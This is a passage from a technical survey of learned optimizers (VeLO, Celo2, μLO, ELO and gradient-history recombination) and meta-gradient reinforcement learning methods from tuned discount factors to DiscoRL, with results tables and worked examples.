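6. Keep the partly trained classifiers and start the next round from there.

A run of 2,000 steps contributes to 40 updates of the optimizer, whereas VeLO's method would have used it for one. The full procedure had 100,000 rounds.

Celo2 also orthogonalizes the network's output for each weight matrix before rescaling it. An update matrix usually changes the layer strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others, and orthogonalization makes these strengths roughly equal. The technique comes from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. Adam, rather than the learned network, updates biases and other one-dimensional parameters.

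To find out which choices mattered, Moudgil and colleagues used a simpler version without orthogonalization or Adam. They trained several variants of it and then used each to train a language model with 30 million parameters.

| Variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Chosen design | 3.812 |
| Output *d* × exp(*m*) instead of *d* alone | 3.900 |
| No rescaling of the output | 3.961 |
| Hidden layers of 4 units instead of 8 | 4.128 |
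| No random factor in step 2 | 4.417 |

Using the standard formula with a separate magnitude worked worse than using the direction alone. People made all these choices by training alternatives and comparing them, so a layer of trial and error remained above the outer loop. The choices had large effects. For example, removing the random factor raised the loss by 0.6, even though the factor affects only the tasks the optimizer learns from.

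### What learned optimizers do

A trained optimizer's behaviour is not obvious from its parameters. In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) worked out much of what four small learned optimizers were doing. Each was a recurrent network that received only the gradient, and each had learned a different task: solving linear regression problems, finding the lowest point of a curved valley, training a classifier on points in a plane, or training a digit classifier.

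The researchers froze an optimizer's memory, fed it a range of gradients and plotted the resulting updates. For plain gradient descent, this plot is a straight line whose slope is set by the learning rate. Momentum shifts the line up or down, and gradient clipping flattens its ends. The plots for the learned optimizers had all these features:

- **Momentum.** When an optimizer's memory is close to a resting state, its contents can be separated into quantities that each follow the rule *q* = *βq* + *αg* + constant, which is the momentum rule with its own coefficient *β* and learning rate *α*. At one stage of its training, an optimizer for linear regression had reproduced momentum almost exactly, with the best possible values of both settings. With more training, it did better than momentum.
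- **Clipping.** Very large gradients produced little more movement than moderately large ones. The effect was strong in the optimizer for the curved valley, where gradients can suddenly become huge, and almost absent in the one for linear regression.
- **Schedules.** In two of the optimizers, the effective learning rate rose and then fell even when the gradient was held at zero. The memory drifted from its starting state towards a resting state, and this drift worked as a clock.
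- **Adaptive learning rates.** After several large gradients in a row, the effective learning rate fell. RMSProp, an older hand-designed optimizer, has a similar effect because it divides by the average size of recent gradients. The learned optimizers did it differently: large gradients pulled the memory towards other resting states, where the slope was shallower.

VeLO also learned to schedule its step sizes, increasing them at the start of training and decreasing them towards the end. The loss often dropped sharply just before the run finished. At any one time, its step sizes for different tensors could differ by a factor of up to a million, unlike those of any hand-designed optimizer in the comparison.

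Most of the behaviour that researchers have explained in learned optimizers follows principles that were already known. The four small optimizers provide the clearest evidence that an outer loop can find such principles unaided, since they received no running averages and had no built-in momentum. VeLO and Celo2 receive averages of past gradients as inputs, so their use of momentum is much less surprising.

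The adaptive learning rate is a new mechanism for a familiar purpose. A better candidate for a new principle is that, in the optimizers for the digit classifier, larger gradients produced smaller updates beyond a certain size. Several optimizers trained from different random starts did this, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not say what benefit it had, if any. Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, still described the inner workings of learned optimizers as not fully understood.

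A comparison with Muon suggests that what Celo2 learned added little to known methods. Moudgil and colleagues set up a version of Celo2 that differed from Muon only in orthogonalizing the output of the learned network instead of ordinary momentum. After training a language model with 124 million parameters, the validation loss was 3.3559 with Celo2 and 3.3564 with Muon. The learned rule matched a very good human design after being trained only on tiny images, but most of the performance seems to come from the parts that people designed.

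Newer training methods deliberately use known update rules. Huang and colleagues first train a learned optimizer to imitate an expert, either Adam or Muon, by matching the direction and length of its updates. They then gradually replace imitation with the usual goal of lowering the loss, so the optimizer can improve on the expert. Starting with imitation makes early outer training more stable, and the full process takes less than seven hours on one H100 GPU.

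### Using a learned optimizer to train itself

A learned optimizer is a neural network, so in principle another learned optimizer, or a copy of itself, could train it. In 2020, Metz and colleagues used their finished optimizer to train new ones from scratch. They compared this to when a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer, becomes complete enough to translate its own code.

Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, used no hand-designed optimizer at any stage. They started with ten learned optimizers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimizer that was training it. At first, the optimizers learned slowly or diverged. After several days, they were about as good as Adam with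 a single learning rate for all tasks. They then improved faster because they were also getting better at training one another. Eventually they beat Adam with a learning rate tuned for each task.

This was a feedback loop, but a limited one. It took ten days on 500,000 processor cores, and the final comparison used the tasks on which the optimizers had trained. People still designed the networks, the tasks and the contest used to select optimizers. Early on, when none of the optimizers worked, that contest must have produced much of the improvement.

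The next attempt, with VeLO, was less successful. Metz and colleagues used VeLO to train several small learned optimizers, and it sometimes matched or beat Adam. But when they repeated VeLO's own training on about 4,000 machines with VeLO as the outer optimizer, the training quickly diverged. VeLO could steadily improve the older, simpler optimizer from 2020, so the failure depended on the design it was training. VeLO's training tasks had included some learned optimizers, but the researchers concluded that training an optimizer like itself was too different from any task it was trained on, and that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". In 2026, Huang and colleagues still used the hand-designed AdamW to train their learned optimizers.

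## Whether learned optimizers transfer to larger models and longer training

Training a learned optimizer takes thousands of inner training runs, so those runs have to be small. The largest model that researchers have trained with Celo2 was about a million times the size of the classifiers it learned from. A learned optimizer is therefore useful for large models only if it works far outside the conditions of its own training, an ability that researchers call meta-generalization. A new training run can differ from the earlier ones in four ways:

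- The model may be wider, with more units in each layer. Each unit then adds up more weight changes, so updates of the same size have a larger effect.
- The model may be deeper. A change in an early layer then passes through more layers before it reaches the output.
- The run may be longer, which gives small errors more steps to build up.
- The task may be different, with gradients of an unfamiliar size or with more noise.

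Most tests of transfer change several things at once. A large language model is wider and deeper than a small image classifier, trains for longer and does a different task, so if a learned optimizer works on the classifier but fails on the language model, the result doesn't show which change was responsible.

### Where VeLO fails

VeLO generalized better to unfamiliar tasks than to unfamiliar model sizes. Metz and colleagues tested it on several kinds of model that were not in its training, such as networks that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from photographs. They also used it to train a 200-million-parameter model to play 46 Atari games from recordings. In both cases, VeLO roughly matched a carefully tuned hand-designed optimizer.

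VeLO did worse as models grew. On vision transformers, which are image models built from attention layers, it matched Adam at the smaller sizes, began to lag at about 300 million parameters and was clearly behind at 650 million. This was a demanding comparison, because researchers had tuned Adam's settings for these models by hand for more than a year. But on a language model with 8 billion parameters, VeLO also did worse than an untuned Adafactor, a relative of Adam that uses less memory. VeLO made less progress per step despite using four times as much data in each, and its training was unstable. Few of the models used to train VeLO had as many as 25 million parameters.

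In a language model with 100 million parameters, one cause of the instability was that the signals inside the network kept growing until the computer could no longer represent them accurately. Metz and colleagues fixed this with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but this added a setting to an optimizer designed to have none.

VeLO, which was trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps, also performed poorly on long runs. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it did far better than a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than the baseline and worse than it had in shorter runs.

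Because each VeLO run is set up for a fixed number of steps, developers can't easily extend it. Metz and colleagues tested four ways of extending a run across 620 tasks. Giving VeLO the new total number of steps usually worked best, but a single run set to the full length from the start still did better 54% of the time. When VeLO took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped immediately. This is a problem for fine-tuning, which always starts from a trained model.

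Among new types of task, VeLO failed most clearly at reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own actions. When VeLO was used with one standard algorithm to train a simulated four-legged robot, the robot learned to walk but earned much less reward than with Adam at its default settings. When the gradients came from evolution strategies, the robot learned only to stand still. Moudgil and colleagues later saw VeLO stall at low scores when training models to play three Atari games.

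VeLO still does well within its size limit. In *PyLO* (2026), Janson, Thérien and colleagues used it to train a 355-million-parameter language model to a loss of 2.89, compared with 2.91 for tuned Adam. An image classifier trained for 150,000 steps reached about 78.4% accuracy with VeLO and 77.2% with Adam.

### Correcting for width

*μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) addressed width with maximal update parametrization, the rule that developers use to carry learning rates from narrow models to wide ones. In the inner layers, μLO divides the learned update by each unit's number of inputs. It also adjusts the starting weights and scales down the final layer's output.

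The researchers trained two designs, a small per-weight network and a version of VeLO, each with and without this correction. All four learned by training three-layer image classifiers with up to 1,024 units per layer, in runs of 1,000 steps. The corrected and uncorrected small networks each took 100 GPU-hours to train.

The uncorrected small network diverged above 2,048 units on wider versions of the classifiers it had been trained on, while the corrected one kept improving. The researchers then ranked six optimizers by training loss after 5,000 steps on five tasks, using the widest networks their resources allowed, with up to 8,192 units per layer.

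| Optimizer | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Small learned network, corrected | 1.6 |
| VeLO design, corrected | 2.0 |
| Adam, corrected | 2.6 |
| AdamW | 3.8 |
| Small learned network, uncorrected | 5.2 |
| VeLO design, uncorrected | 5.8 |

Thérien and colleagues tuned Adam and AdamW separately for each task, trying more than 500 combinations of settings, but only at a width of 1,024 and for 1,000 steps. Because AdamW's best learning rate changes with width, its rank on the widest networks probably understates how well it could perform there. They acknowledge that it wasn't feasible for them to tune it at every width. Corrected Adam is a fairer comparison, since the correction is meant to make its settings carry over across widths.

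The theory covers only width, but the correction also helped with deeper networks and longer training. Corrected optimizers trained 16-layer networks stably after learning on three-layer networks. They also kept lowering the loss for 25,000 steps, 25 times the length of the runs they had learned from. The uncorrected small-network optimizer diverged immediately on the deepest image classifier and after 8,000 steps on a language model. Thérien and colleagues suspect that keeping the signals inside a network steady helps with width, depth and training length.

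When Janson and colleagues trained their image classifier with the corrected small network, however, the 150,000-step run diverged after 65,000 steps, and accuracy never exceeded 62%. Adding an ordinary cosine learning-rate schedule kept training stable to the end and raised accuracy to 71%, still below Adam's 77.2%. On the language model with 355 million parameters, the loss was 3.18, compared with 2.91 for Adam.

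### Leaving the step size to the user

Celo2 avoids many of these failures by learning only the direction of each update and letting the user's learning rate set its size. It divides the network's output for each layer by its root mean square, a measure of typical size. In a layer with two weights, outputs of 3 and 4 become 0.85 and 1.13. If unfamiliar gradients make the outputs a hundred times larger, the result is the same.

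A rule with this design, learned in 4.5 GPU-hours, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model stably and reached a lower loss than AdamW or VeLO. It also beat both on an image classifier trained for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as any run used to train the rule. There it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On the three Atari games where VeLO stalled, it did about as well as tuned AdamW.

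The direction of Celo2's updates transferred to larger models much better than the step size did. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. The best learning rate, which scales the step size, was 0.00046 for a 30-million-parameter language model and 0.00002 for a 1.3-billion-parameter one, about 23 times lower.

The lead over AdamW at 1.3 billion parameters may also be partly due to a poorly tuned baseline. Moudgil and colleagues took AdamW's learning rates from earlier work, some of which used larger searches than their own, and tuned the weight decay themselves. At 1.3 billion parameters they used a learning rate of 0.0002, the same as OpenAI's original recipe for a GPT-3 model of that size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) shows that tuning a single hyperparameter in the GPT-3 recipe can double the speed of training.

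### Training on the later stages of long runs

Huang and colleagues kept Celo2's design but trained it with their own method, ELO, which combines early imitation of Muon with inner runs that resume from a saved state. When they raised the chance of resuming from 10% to 90%, the longest inner run grew from about 5,000 steps to 91,000. Frequent resuming worsened results on a small image test but improved them on a 124-million-parameter language model, and the researchers settled on 80%.

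The study compared optimizers on three language models. For each optimizer, it tested seven learning rates, with a higher range for Muon, and used the middle-sized model to choose among four weight decay values.

| Parameters | Training steps | Lowest validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 18,311 | ELO version of Celo2 |
| 124 million | 19,074 | ELO version of Celo2 |
| 1.3 billion | 19,274 | Muon |

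The three runs had almost the same number of steps, so model size probably explains why Muon moved ahead. The ELO version still beat AdamW and the original Celo2 on the largest model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They suggest adding the kind of width correction used in μLO.

On ImageNet, the ELO version reached 76.4% accuracy with a vision transformer, while AdamW reached 74.0%. With ResNet-50, the ELO version reached 76.1% and AdamW 75.8%. The learned optimizers tended to overfit and needed stronger random alterations to the training images, so the researchers tuned the strength of the alterations separately for each optimizer. They didn't test Muon on these image models.

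### Recombining old gradients

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes a learned optimizer that stores averages of past gradients over separate periods. The first period holds the latest gradient, the second an average of up to two earlier ones, the third up to four, and so on. A network with 37,389 parameters sets how much each period contributes to the update, separately for each group of up to 256 weights.

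Suppose that for one weight the three most recent averages are 0.004, 0.001 and −0.002, and the network gives them shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The combined gradient is 0.0019. The network also outputs a multiplier between 0 and 2 for the whole group. If the multiplier is 1, the weight falls by 0.0019.

The researchers trained this network by backpropagation through windows of 20 steps, which most of the field had abandoned for evolution strategies. It learned from four models with at most 8,450 weights, in runs of 160 steps, and the whole process took 0.87 GPU-hours. They compared it with other optimizers on 12 small tasks. The table gives validation loss for the language models and test accuracy for the rest.

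| Task | New optimizer | VeLO | Celo2 | Default Adam | Best tuned hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny (predicts missing words) | 3.46 | 3.85 | 5.16 | 3.78 | 3.64 |
| GPT-Tiny (predicts the next word) | 4.28 | 4.23 | 4.54 | 4.29 | 4.25 |
| Vision transformer | 31.2% | 35.2% | 15.9% | 25.4% | 33.5% |
| Average of nine graph tasks | 76.4% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 73.8% | 76.2% |

The last column shows the best of four optimizers. Choi and colleagues chose each one's settings by validation loss, usually from a few learning rates, but kept the learning rate constant during training. A schedule would probably have helped. They did not compare with Muon.

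The clearest win, on BERT-Tiny, is also less impressive than it looks because the learned optimizer updated only about a tenth of the model's weights. Adam updated the tables that convert between words and numbers, which contain most of the weights. When the learned optimizer updated all the weights, the loss was 3.76, worse than with tuned Adam.

Celo2's poor scores show how much it depends on a well-chosen learning rate. Choi and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.001 for the images and graphs, while the best rate for the vision transformer in Moudgil and colleagues' tests was less than a twentieth of that.

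The new optimizer transferred well to longer training. Over 250,000 steps, more than 1,500 times the length of the runs it was trained on, it stayed ahead of default Adam on BERT-Tiny and nearly matched it on GPT-Tiny. The evidence that it transfers to larger models is much weaker. On BERT-Base (109.5 million parameters), both optimizers ended with a loss of 7.41. The far smaller BERT-Tiny reached less than half that loss on the same kind of task, so neither optimizer had trained BERT-Base properly.

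### How much of the transfer is learned

People designed many of the features that make these optimizers transfer. The μLO comparison is the clearest evidence, because it tested two versions with the same architecture, training tasks and compute. On wide networks, the version with a scaling rule derived by hand trained steadily, while the version without it diverged.

Celo2's normalization was also designed by hand, but the network has to be trained with it. On a language model with 30 million parameters, adding normalization to a network already trained without it gave a loss of 3.99, slightly worse than the 3.96 without normalization. The network apparently learns a different rule when normalization sets the size of its updates.

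Like Muon, Celo2 uses orthogonalization and applies Adam to one-dimensional parameters. Moudgil and colleagues found that adding these parts to an already trained optimizer network lowered the loss, and that training the network with them helped more. Without either part, normalization and the learned rule were still enough to train a language model with 124 million parameters stably, but the parts from Muon made the results more competitive.

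Celo2 nearly tied with Muon on that model after a search over seven learning rates for Celo2 and ten for Muon. The near tie also required copying another of Muon's settings, which multiplies the updates to the inner layers by 0.2. Without that setting, Celo2's loss was 3.368, worse than Muon's 3.356.

ELO provides better evidence that learning itself helps. Huang and colleagues also applied it to a small network with neither normalized output nor orthogonalization. With ordinary outer-loop training, this network trained a vision transformer to 32.1% accuracy. With ELO, it reached 75.2%. Much of the improvement came from imitating Adam, but the imitation faded out during training, and the finished optimizer beat a tuned AdamW, which reached 74.0%. On ResNet-50 it did worse than AdamW, reaching 74.1% compared with 75.8%.

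Choi and colleagues tested whether their network's learned shares mattered by replacing them with equal shares for every period. With the multiplier fixed at 1, all three vision transformers diverged with equal shares, while all three with learned shares finished training. The learned shares clearly matter to this design, but equal shares are a weak alternative. A fixed rule that gives recent gradients more weight, as ordinary momentum does, would have been a harder test.

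### Memory and time per step

A learned optimizer can reach a given loss in fewer steps but take more time overall, because each step runs a small network for every weight or group of weights. Celo2 also uses more memory than Adam because it keeps more running averages. Including the weight itself, Celo2 stores about five numbers per weight, while Adam stores three. At four bytes per number, these take up about 20 GB with Celo2 and 12 GB with Adam for a model with a billion weights.

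Temporary storage can be a larger problem. The small network in μLO uses 39 input numbers for each weight, which would take 156 GB for a billion weights if they were all stored at once. When Janson and colleagues tried to train a model of this size with the original software, it ran out of memory on an 80 GB chip. Their PyLO software calculates the inputs in the chip's fastest memory, uses them immediately and recalculates them when necessary. This let the model fit and saved a lot of time. They measured the following times on one A100 chip for the language model with 355 million parameters.

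| Optimizer | Optimizer's share of each step | Whole step | Increase over Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 20 ms | 610 ms | – |
| VeLO, PyLO | 284 ms | 874 ms | 43% |
| μLO network, PyLO | 319 ms | 909 ms | 49% |
| VeLO, basic version | 2,379 ms | 2,969 ms | 387% |
| μLO network, basic version | 2,872 ms | 3,462 ms | 468% |

The optimizer runs once per step regardless of batch size, so larger batches reduce its share of the total time. Developers can also divide the optimizer's work among several chips, with each chip updating part of the model. For a 125-million-parameter language model on four H100 chips, this cut the extra time over Adam to 9% for the μLO network and 13% for VeLO. Muon took about 2% longer than Adam.

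Celo2's small network adds almost no time per step, according to Moudgil and colleagues, but orthogonalization makes each step take about 1.3 times as long as a step of Adam. Celo2 therefore needs at least 23% fewer steps than Adam to finish sooner. Better software can reduce this overhead. NVIDIA reports that its implementation of Muon, which uses the same kind of orthogonalization, trains large language models only slightly more slowly than AdamW.

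### Use in large production runs

No developer is publicly known to have trained a large production model with a learned optimizer, though some may have done so privately. Janson and colleagues write that VeLO is seldom used, and Huang and colleagues write that hand-designed optimizers remain dominant in practice. The largest language model in any of these tests had 8 billion parameters, and VeLO trained it poorly. The largest one that a learned optimizer trained successfully had 1.3 billion parameters.

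Muon, introduced in 2024, has spread much faster. According to NVIDIA, developers used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the leading open models. Its adoption makes it less likely that learned optimizers are little used simply because developers are unwilling to replace Adam. Muon works at the model sizes developers need, and the best learned optimizer still trailed it at 1.3 billion parameters.

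## Meta-gradient reinforcement learning, from tuned discount factors to discovered learning rules

A learned optimizer still follows the gradient of a loss that people wrote. In reinforcement learning, that loss is difficult to design because no dataset lists the right actions. Researchers have used gradient descent to make more and more of the design decisions, from one or two numbers in 2018 to a whole learning rule by 2025.

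The model being trained, called an agent, has a policy, a network that gives the probability of each possible action. After each action the agent may receive a reward, such as points in a video game. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, weighted by a discount factor, *γ*, between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by *γ*, the one after that by *γ*², and so on. If the remaining rewards are 0, 0 and 10 and *γ* is 0.9, the return is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A second output of the network, called the critic, predicts the return. The policy update makes the chosen action more likely if the return is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower.

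### Tuning the discount factor during play

Small changes in the discount factor *γ* greatly affect how much distant rewards count. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value with *γ* = 0.99 and 61% with *γ* = 0.995. A high *γ* lets the agent plan further ahead, but it also makes every return depend on more chance events. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) point out in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that agents often learn faster with a low *γ* at first, so the best setting may change during training.

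They therefore adjust *γ* by gradient while the agent plays. Leaving out the terms that train the critic and keep the agent's actions varied, the policy update is

*θ*′ = *θ* + *η* × (*g* − *v*) × ∇log *π*(*A*|*S*),

where *θ* is the agent's weights, *η* the learning rate, *g* the return and *v* the critic's prediction. The last factor is the change in weights that makes action *A* more likely in situation *S*. Only *g* varies with *γ*, since the method treats the critic's predictions as fixed, so

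d*θ*′/d*γ* = *η* × (d*g*/d*γ*) × ∇log *π*(*A*|*S*).

In the example, d*g*/d*γ* is 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18, so raising *γ* by 0.01 raises the return by about 0.18. If the critic had predicted a return of 6, this increase would make the update strengthen the action by about 9% more.

The outer loop then measures the updated policy on a later stretch of play, marked here with primes. On that stretch, the direction that improves the policy is (*g*′ − *v*′) × ∇log *π*′(*A*′|*S*′). Multiplying the two expressions gives the meta-gradient:

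*η* × (d*g*/d*γ*) × (*g*′ − *v*′) × [∇log *π*(*A*|*S*) · ∇log *π*′(*A*′|*S*′)].

As in hypergradient descent, the core of the meta-gradient is a dot product of two successive gradients. If strengthening the earlier action also makes the later one more likely, and the later one turned out better than predicted, the meta-gradient is positive and *γ* increases.

The later return, *g*′, has to use a fixed reference discount, which researchers still have to choose. If that discount could change, then in a game with only positive rewards the outer loop could raise its score by raising *γ*, without improving play.

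Xu and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, using IMPALA, an agent that collects experience on many machines at once. They also tuned *λ*, which sets how much the return relies on observed rewards rather than the critic's predictions. The table gives the median score across games, where 0% matches random play and 100% matches a human player. Each game began from a position reached in human play.

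| Tuned by gradient | Discount of 0.99 | Discount of 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 144.4% | 211.9% |
| *λ* | 156.6% | 214.2% |
| *γ* | 233.2% | 267.9% |
| *γ* and *λ* | 221.6% | 292.9% |

The discount in the column headings is the agent's own in the first two rows and the reference discount in the last two. Changing the discount by hand from 0.99 to 0.995 raised the score by 67.5 points, and the best meta-gradient version added another 81. With the other standard way of starting games, the gain over the hand-tuned agent was smaller, from 257.1% to 287.6%. Tuning by gradient from the poor reference value of 0.99 still beat the hand-tuned agent in both tests.

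Xu and colleagues also had to give the current *γ* to the policy and critic as an input. When *γ* changes, the critic's old predictions become wrong because they estimate returns under the old discount. Without this input, tuning *γ* produced a median of 183%, worse than not tuning it at all.

### Agents that tune most of their own loss

*A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extended this to every differentiable hyperparameter of IMPALA's loss. These include the weights on its three terms, which train the policy, train the critic and keep the agent's actions varied.

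IMPALA's machines play with slightly outdated policies, so the agent reweights their experience and caps the weights to limit noise. The derivative with respect to the cap is not smooth, so Zahavy and colleagues used a continuous relaxation, mixing capped and uncapped weights and tuning the proportions. A variant that also tuned the cap directly had a median Atari score of 301%, compared with 364% for the full agent.

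The untuned baseline scored 243%. Some of the improvement came from two extra policies and critics, which shared the agent's lower layers and gave those layers more to learn from, but tuning helped with or without them. Scores generally rose as the outer loop tuned more settings, up to about 20. On simulated robot tasks, where agents learned from measurements such as joint positions, tuning raised the mean score from 217 to 389.

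However, the outer loop tuned all these settings to reduce IMPALA's original loss, whose weights and discount people had set. In most games, the main policy's discount converged to the outer loss's value of 0.995. When Zahavy and colleagues varied two of the outer loss's settings across five games, the self-tuning agent beat IMPALA in 72% of the comparisons for one setting and 80% for the other, but poor values still lowered its performance.

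A recent application shows how much the outer objective matters. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) trains agents entirely from recorded experience. These agents must balance imitating the recordings against following a critic that may be wrong about actions missing from them, and one-step meta-gradients adjust that balance during training. The method raised the average score of TD3+BC, an established algorithm, from 61.2 to 83.0 across 15 simulated tasks. Part of this gain probably came from splitting the agent's policy in two, one for acting and one for training the critic. With the same split, the score was 78.8 when the outer objective judged updates to the acting policy only by the critic's estimate of improvement, and 83.0 when it also penalized updates where the critic's slope changed quickly.

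### Experience that depends on the meta-parameters

A reinforcement learning agent collects its own data, so changing a meta-parameter such as the learning rate also changes the data, unlike in ordinary training on a fixed dataset. For example, a higher learning rate might make a game agent more likely to enter a room containing a key and so learn to use the key. Backpropagation through the recorded updates treats the experience as fixed, so the resulting meta-gradient omits this benefit.

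An unbiased meta-gradient therefore needs a second term, called a sampling correction. For each earlier update, it estimates how the meta-parameter changed the probability of the experience the agent collected, and multiplies this by the rewards that came later. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) report that most algorithms, including that of Xu and colleagues, omit this term.

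They tested the effect of the omission on a simple problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The meta-parameters were two learning rates, one for early training and one for late. The uncorrected gradient moved the rates away from a local optimum, while with the corrected gradient they converged to the same point as with finite differences.

But the correction makes the estimate much noisier. Returns are already noisy because both the agent's actions and the game involve chance. The correction credits each later reward to all the experience in every earlier update, so larger batches, which normally reduce noise, increase its variance. With differentiation through the whole 79-update run, the corrected estimate's variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of an uncorrected estimate truncated to one update.

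Truncation therefore reduces noise as well as memory use, but it introduces its own bias. In a small grid world whose rewards switched places every 6,400 steps, the truncation length largely determined how good a solution the outer loop found. The correction seemed to help with short truncation windows but made learning very slow with long ones. Evolution strategies learned quickly and then got worse. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that all the estimators had severe drawbacks, although they tested only a few simple problems.

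When settings change during training, the goal is a schedule that works well over the agent's whole lifetime, but each outer step optimizes only the next few updates. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a large gap between these two objectives and notes that it makes an unbiased meta-gradient hard to define.

### Short-sighted outer objectives

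The critic can also bias the outer loop toward short-term rewards. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022), in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function*, noticed that the outer loss computes its return with the reference discount but uses a critic trained with the agent's current discount, which is usually lower.

Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or 10 after 100 steps. With a reference discount of 0.99, the delayed reward is worth about 3.7, so waiting is better. A critic trained with a discount of 0.95 values it at 0.06. The outer loop then favours the immediate reward and lowers the discount when it should raise it.

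In a toy game built around this kind of choice, the standard methods never escaped the short-sighted policy. Adding a second critic, trained with the reference discount, solved the problem with little extra computation. In the video game Snake, agents reached the maximum score with or without the second critic, but they learned faster with it.

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, address short horizons more generally by using the agent's own future as a target. Their method works as follows:

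1. Train the agent for a few updates with the current meta-parameters.
2. Continue for several more updates, ending with one ordinary gradient step on the real objective. The result is the target.
3. Adjust the meta-parameters so that the updates in step 1 alone would have landed closer to the target.

In the one-weight model with the loss ½*θ*², a weight that starts at 1 with a learning rate of 0.1 reaches 0.9 after one step and 0.729 after two more. A higher learning rate would move the 0.9 closer to 0.729 and shrink the squared distance between them, so the outer loop raises the rate. The two extra steps influence the result, but the computer never differentiates through them.

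For agents, the method compares action probabilities instead of weights, which makes the outer problem less sensitive to the shape of the agent's loss. The method set a new Atari record for agents that don't use a model of the game. Its guarantee of improvement assumes no noise. Bonnet and colleagues note that the record-setting agent was still worse than humans at three games with long-delayed rewards.

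### A learning rule from toy worlds

Tuning hyperparameters changes the numbers in a human-designed loss but keeps its form. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of that loss with a network called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Researchers usually decide that an agent should predict its return. With LPG, each agent instead outputs 30 numbers, *y*, with no predefined meaning, and the outer loop determines how they are used.

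LPG is an LSTM that reads a stretch of experience backwards, from the last step to the first. At each step it receives the reward, whether the game ended, the discount factor, the probability of the chosen action, and the agent's predictions for the current and next situations. It outputs a number *p* and a target *ŷ*. The agent's weights then change in proportion to

*p* × ∇log *π*(*A*|*S*) − *c* × ∇*D*(*y*, *ŷ*),

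where *D* measures how much the predictions differ from their target and *c* is a constant. The usual policy update is the special case in which *p* is the return minus the critic's prediction. LPG never sees the screen or the list of actions, so the same rule can train agents for completely different games.

The outer loop trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grids where an agent collects objects. Many agents learned in parallel, and the outer loop differentiated through short windows of their updates. Training was unstable because the agents' predictions are useless until LPG has learned both what they should mean and how to use them. Removing any one of several stabilizing terms tended to make training fail.

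Differences between environments also made LPG harder to train. If an agent's learning rate is too high for one environment and too low for another, the two environments' meta-gradients push LPG in opposite directions. The researchers therefore ran a separate search for a suitable learning rate in each environment. People still had to choose the learning rates for new games.

LPG beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm with a critic, on most of the toy environments. A simple network could recover the agents' expected returns from their predictions, even at discount factors lower than the one used in training. The outer loop had therefore produced something like a critic. A version of LPG that used an ordinary critic and learned only *p* did much worse.

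LPG then trained agents on Atari games, which are far more complex than the toy environments. The agents beat human players on 14 games, but LPG performed worse than A2C overall. Performance rose quickly with the number of training environments, which suggested that a larger and more varied set might produce a competitive rule.

### DiscoRL

DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, tested that idea. On the project's page, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe replacing LPG's toy worlds with established collections of video games. As with LPG, a network, which they call the meta-network, produces the targets. It now sets target probabilities for the actions themselves, as well as targets for predictions without a fixed meaning. The discovery loop works as follows:

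1. Give the meta-network random weights, and start a large population of agents, each in its own environment.
2. Let the agents play. From their actions, rewards and predictions, the meta-network computes targets.
3. Update each agent's weights so that its outputs move towards the targets.
4. Measure how well the updated agents perform, and differentiate through their updates to find how the meta-network's weights should change.
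5. Change the meta-network, let the agents continue, and replace those that have reached the end of their training.

At first the targets are random and the agents learn nothing useful. After discovery, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and the network can train new agents from scratch.

The researchers made two main versions of the rule. Disco57 was trained on 57 Atari games. Disco103 was trained on the same games plus ProcGen, whose games have randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. Running hundreds of agents in parallel required several ways of saving memory, including mixed-mode differentiation, which Kemaev and colleagues developed.

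Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, according to Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*. Even if each core is counted as a whole chip, that is about 170 chip-months, compared with roughly 4,000 for the learned optimizer VeLO. Each agent ran for between 20 million and 200 million steps, and Disco57 performed best after about 34 billion steps across all its games.

Atari results alone are weak evidence of transfer, because both versions had trained on those games. Results from environments they had never used are better evidence. Disco57 worked on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and the researchers tested both versions on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on a number of benchmarks. The rule also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than those used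 to discover it, and it improved as the set of training environments grew.

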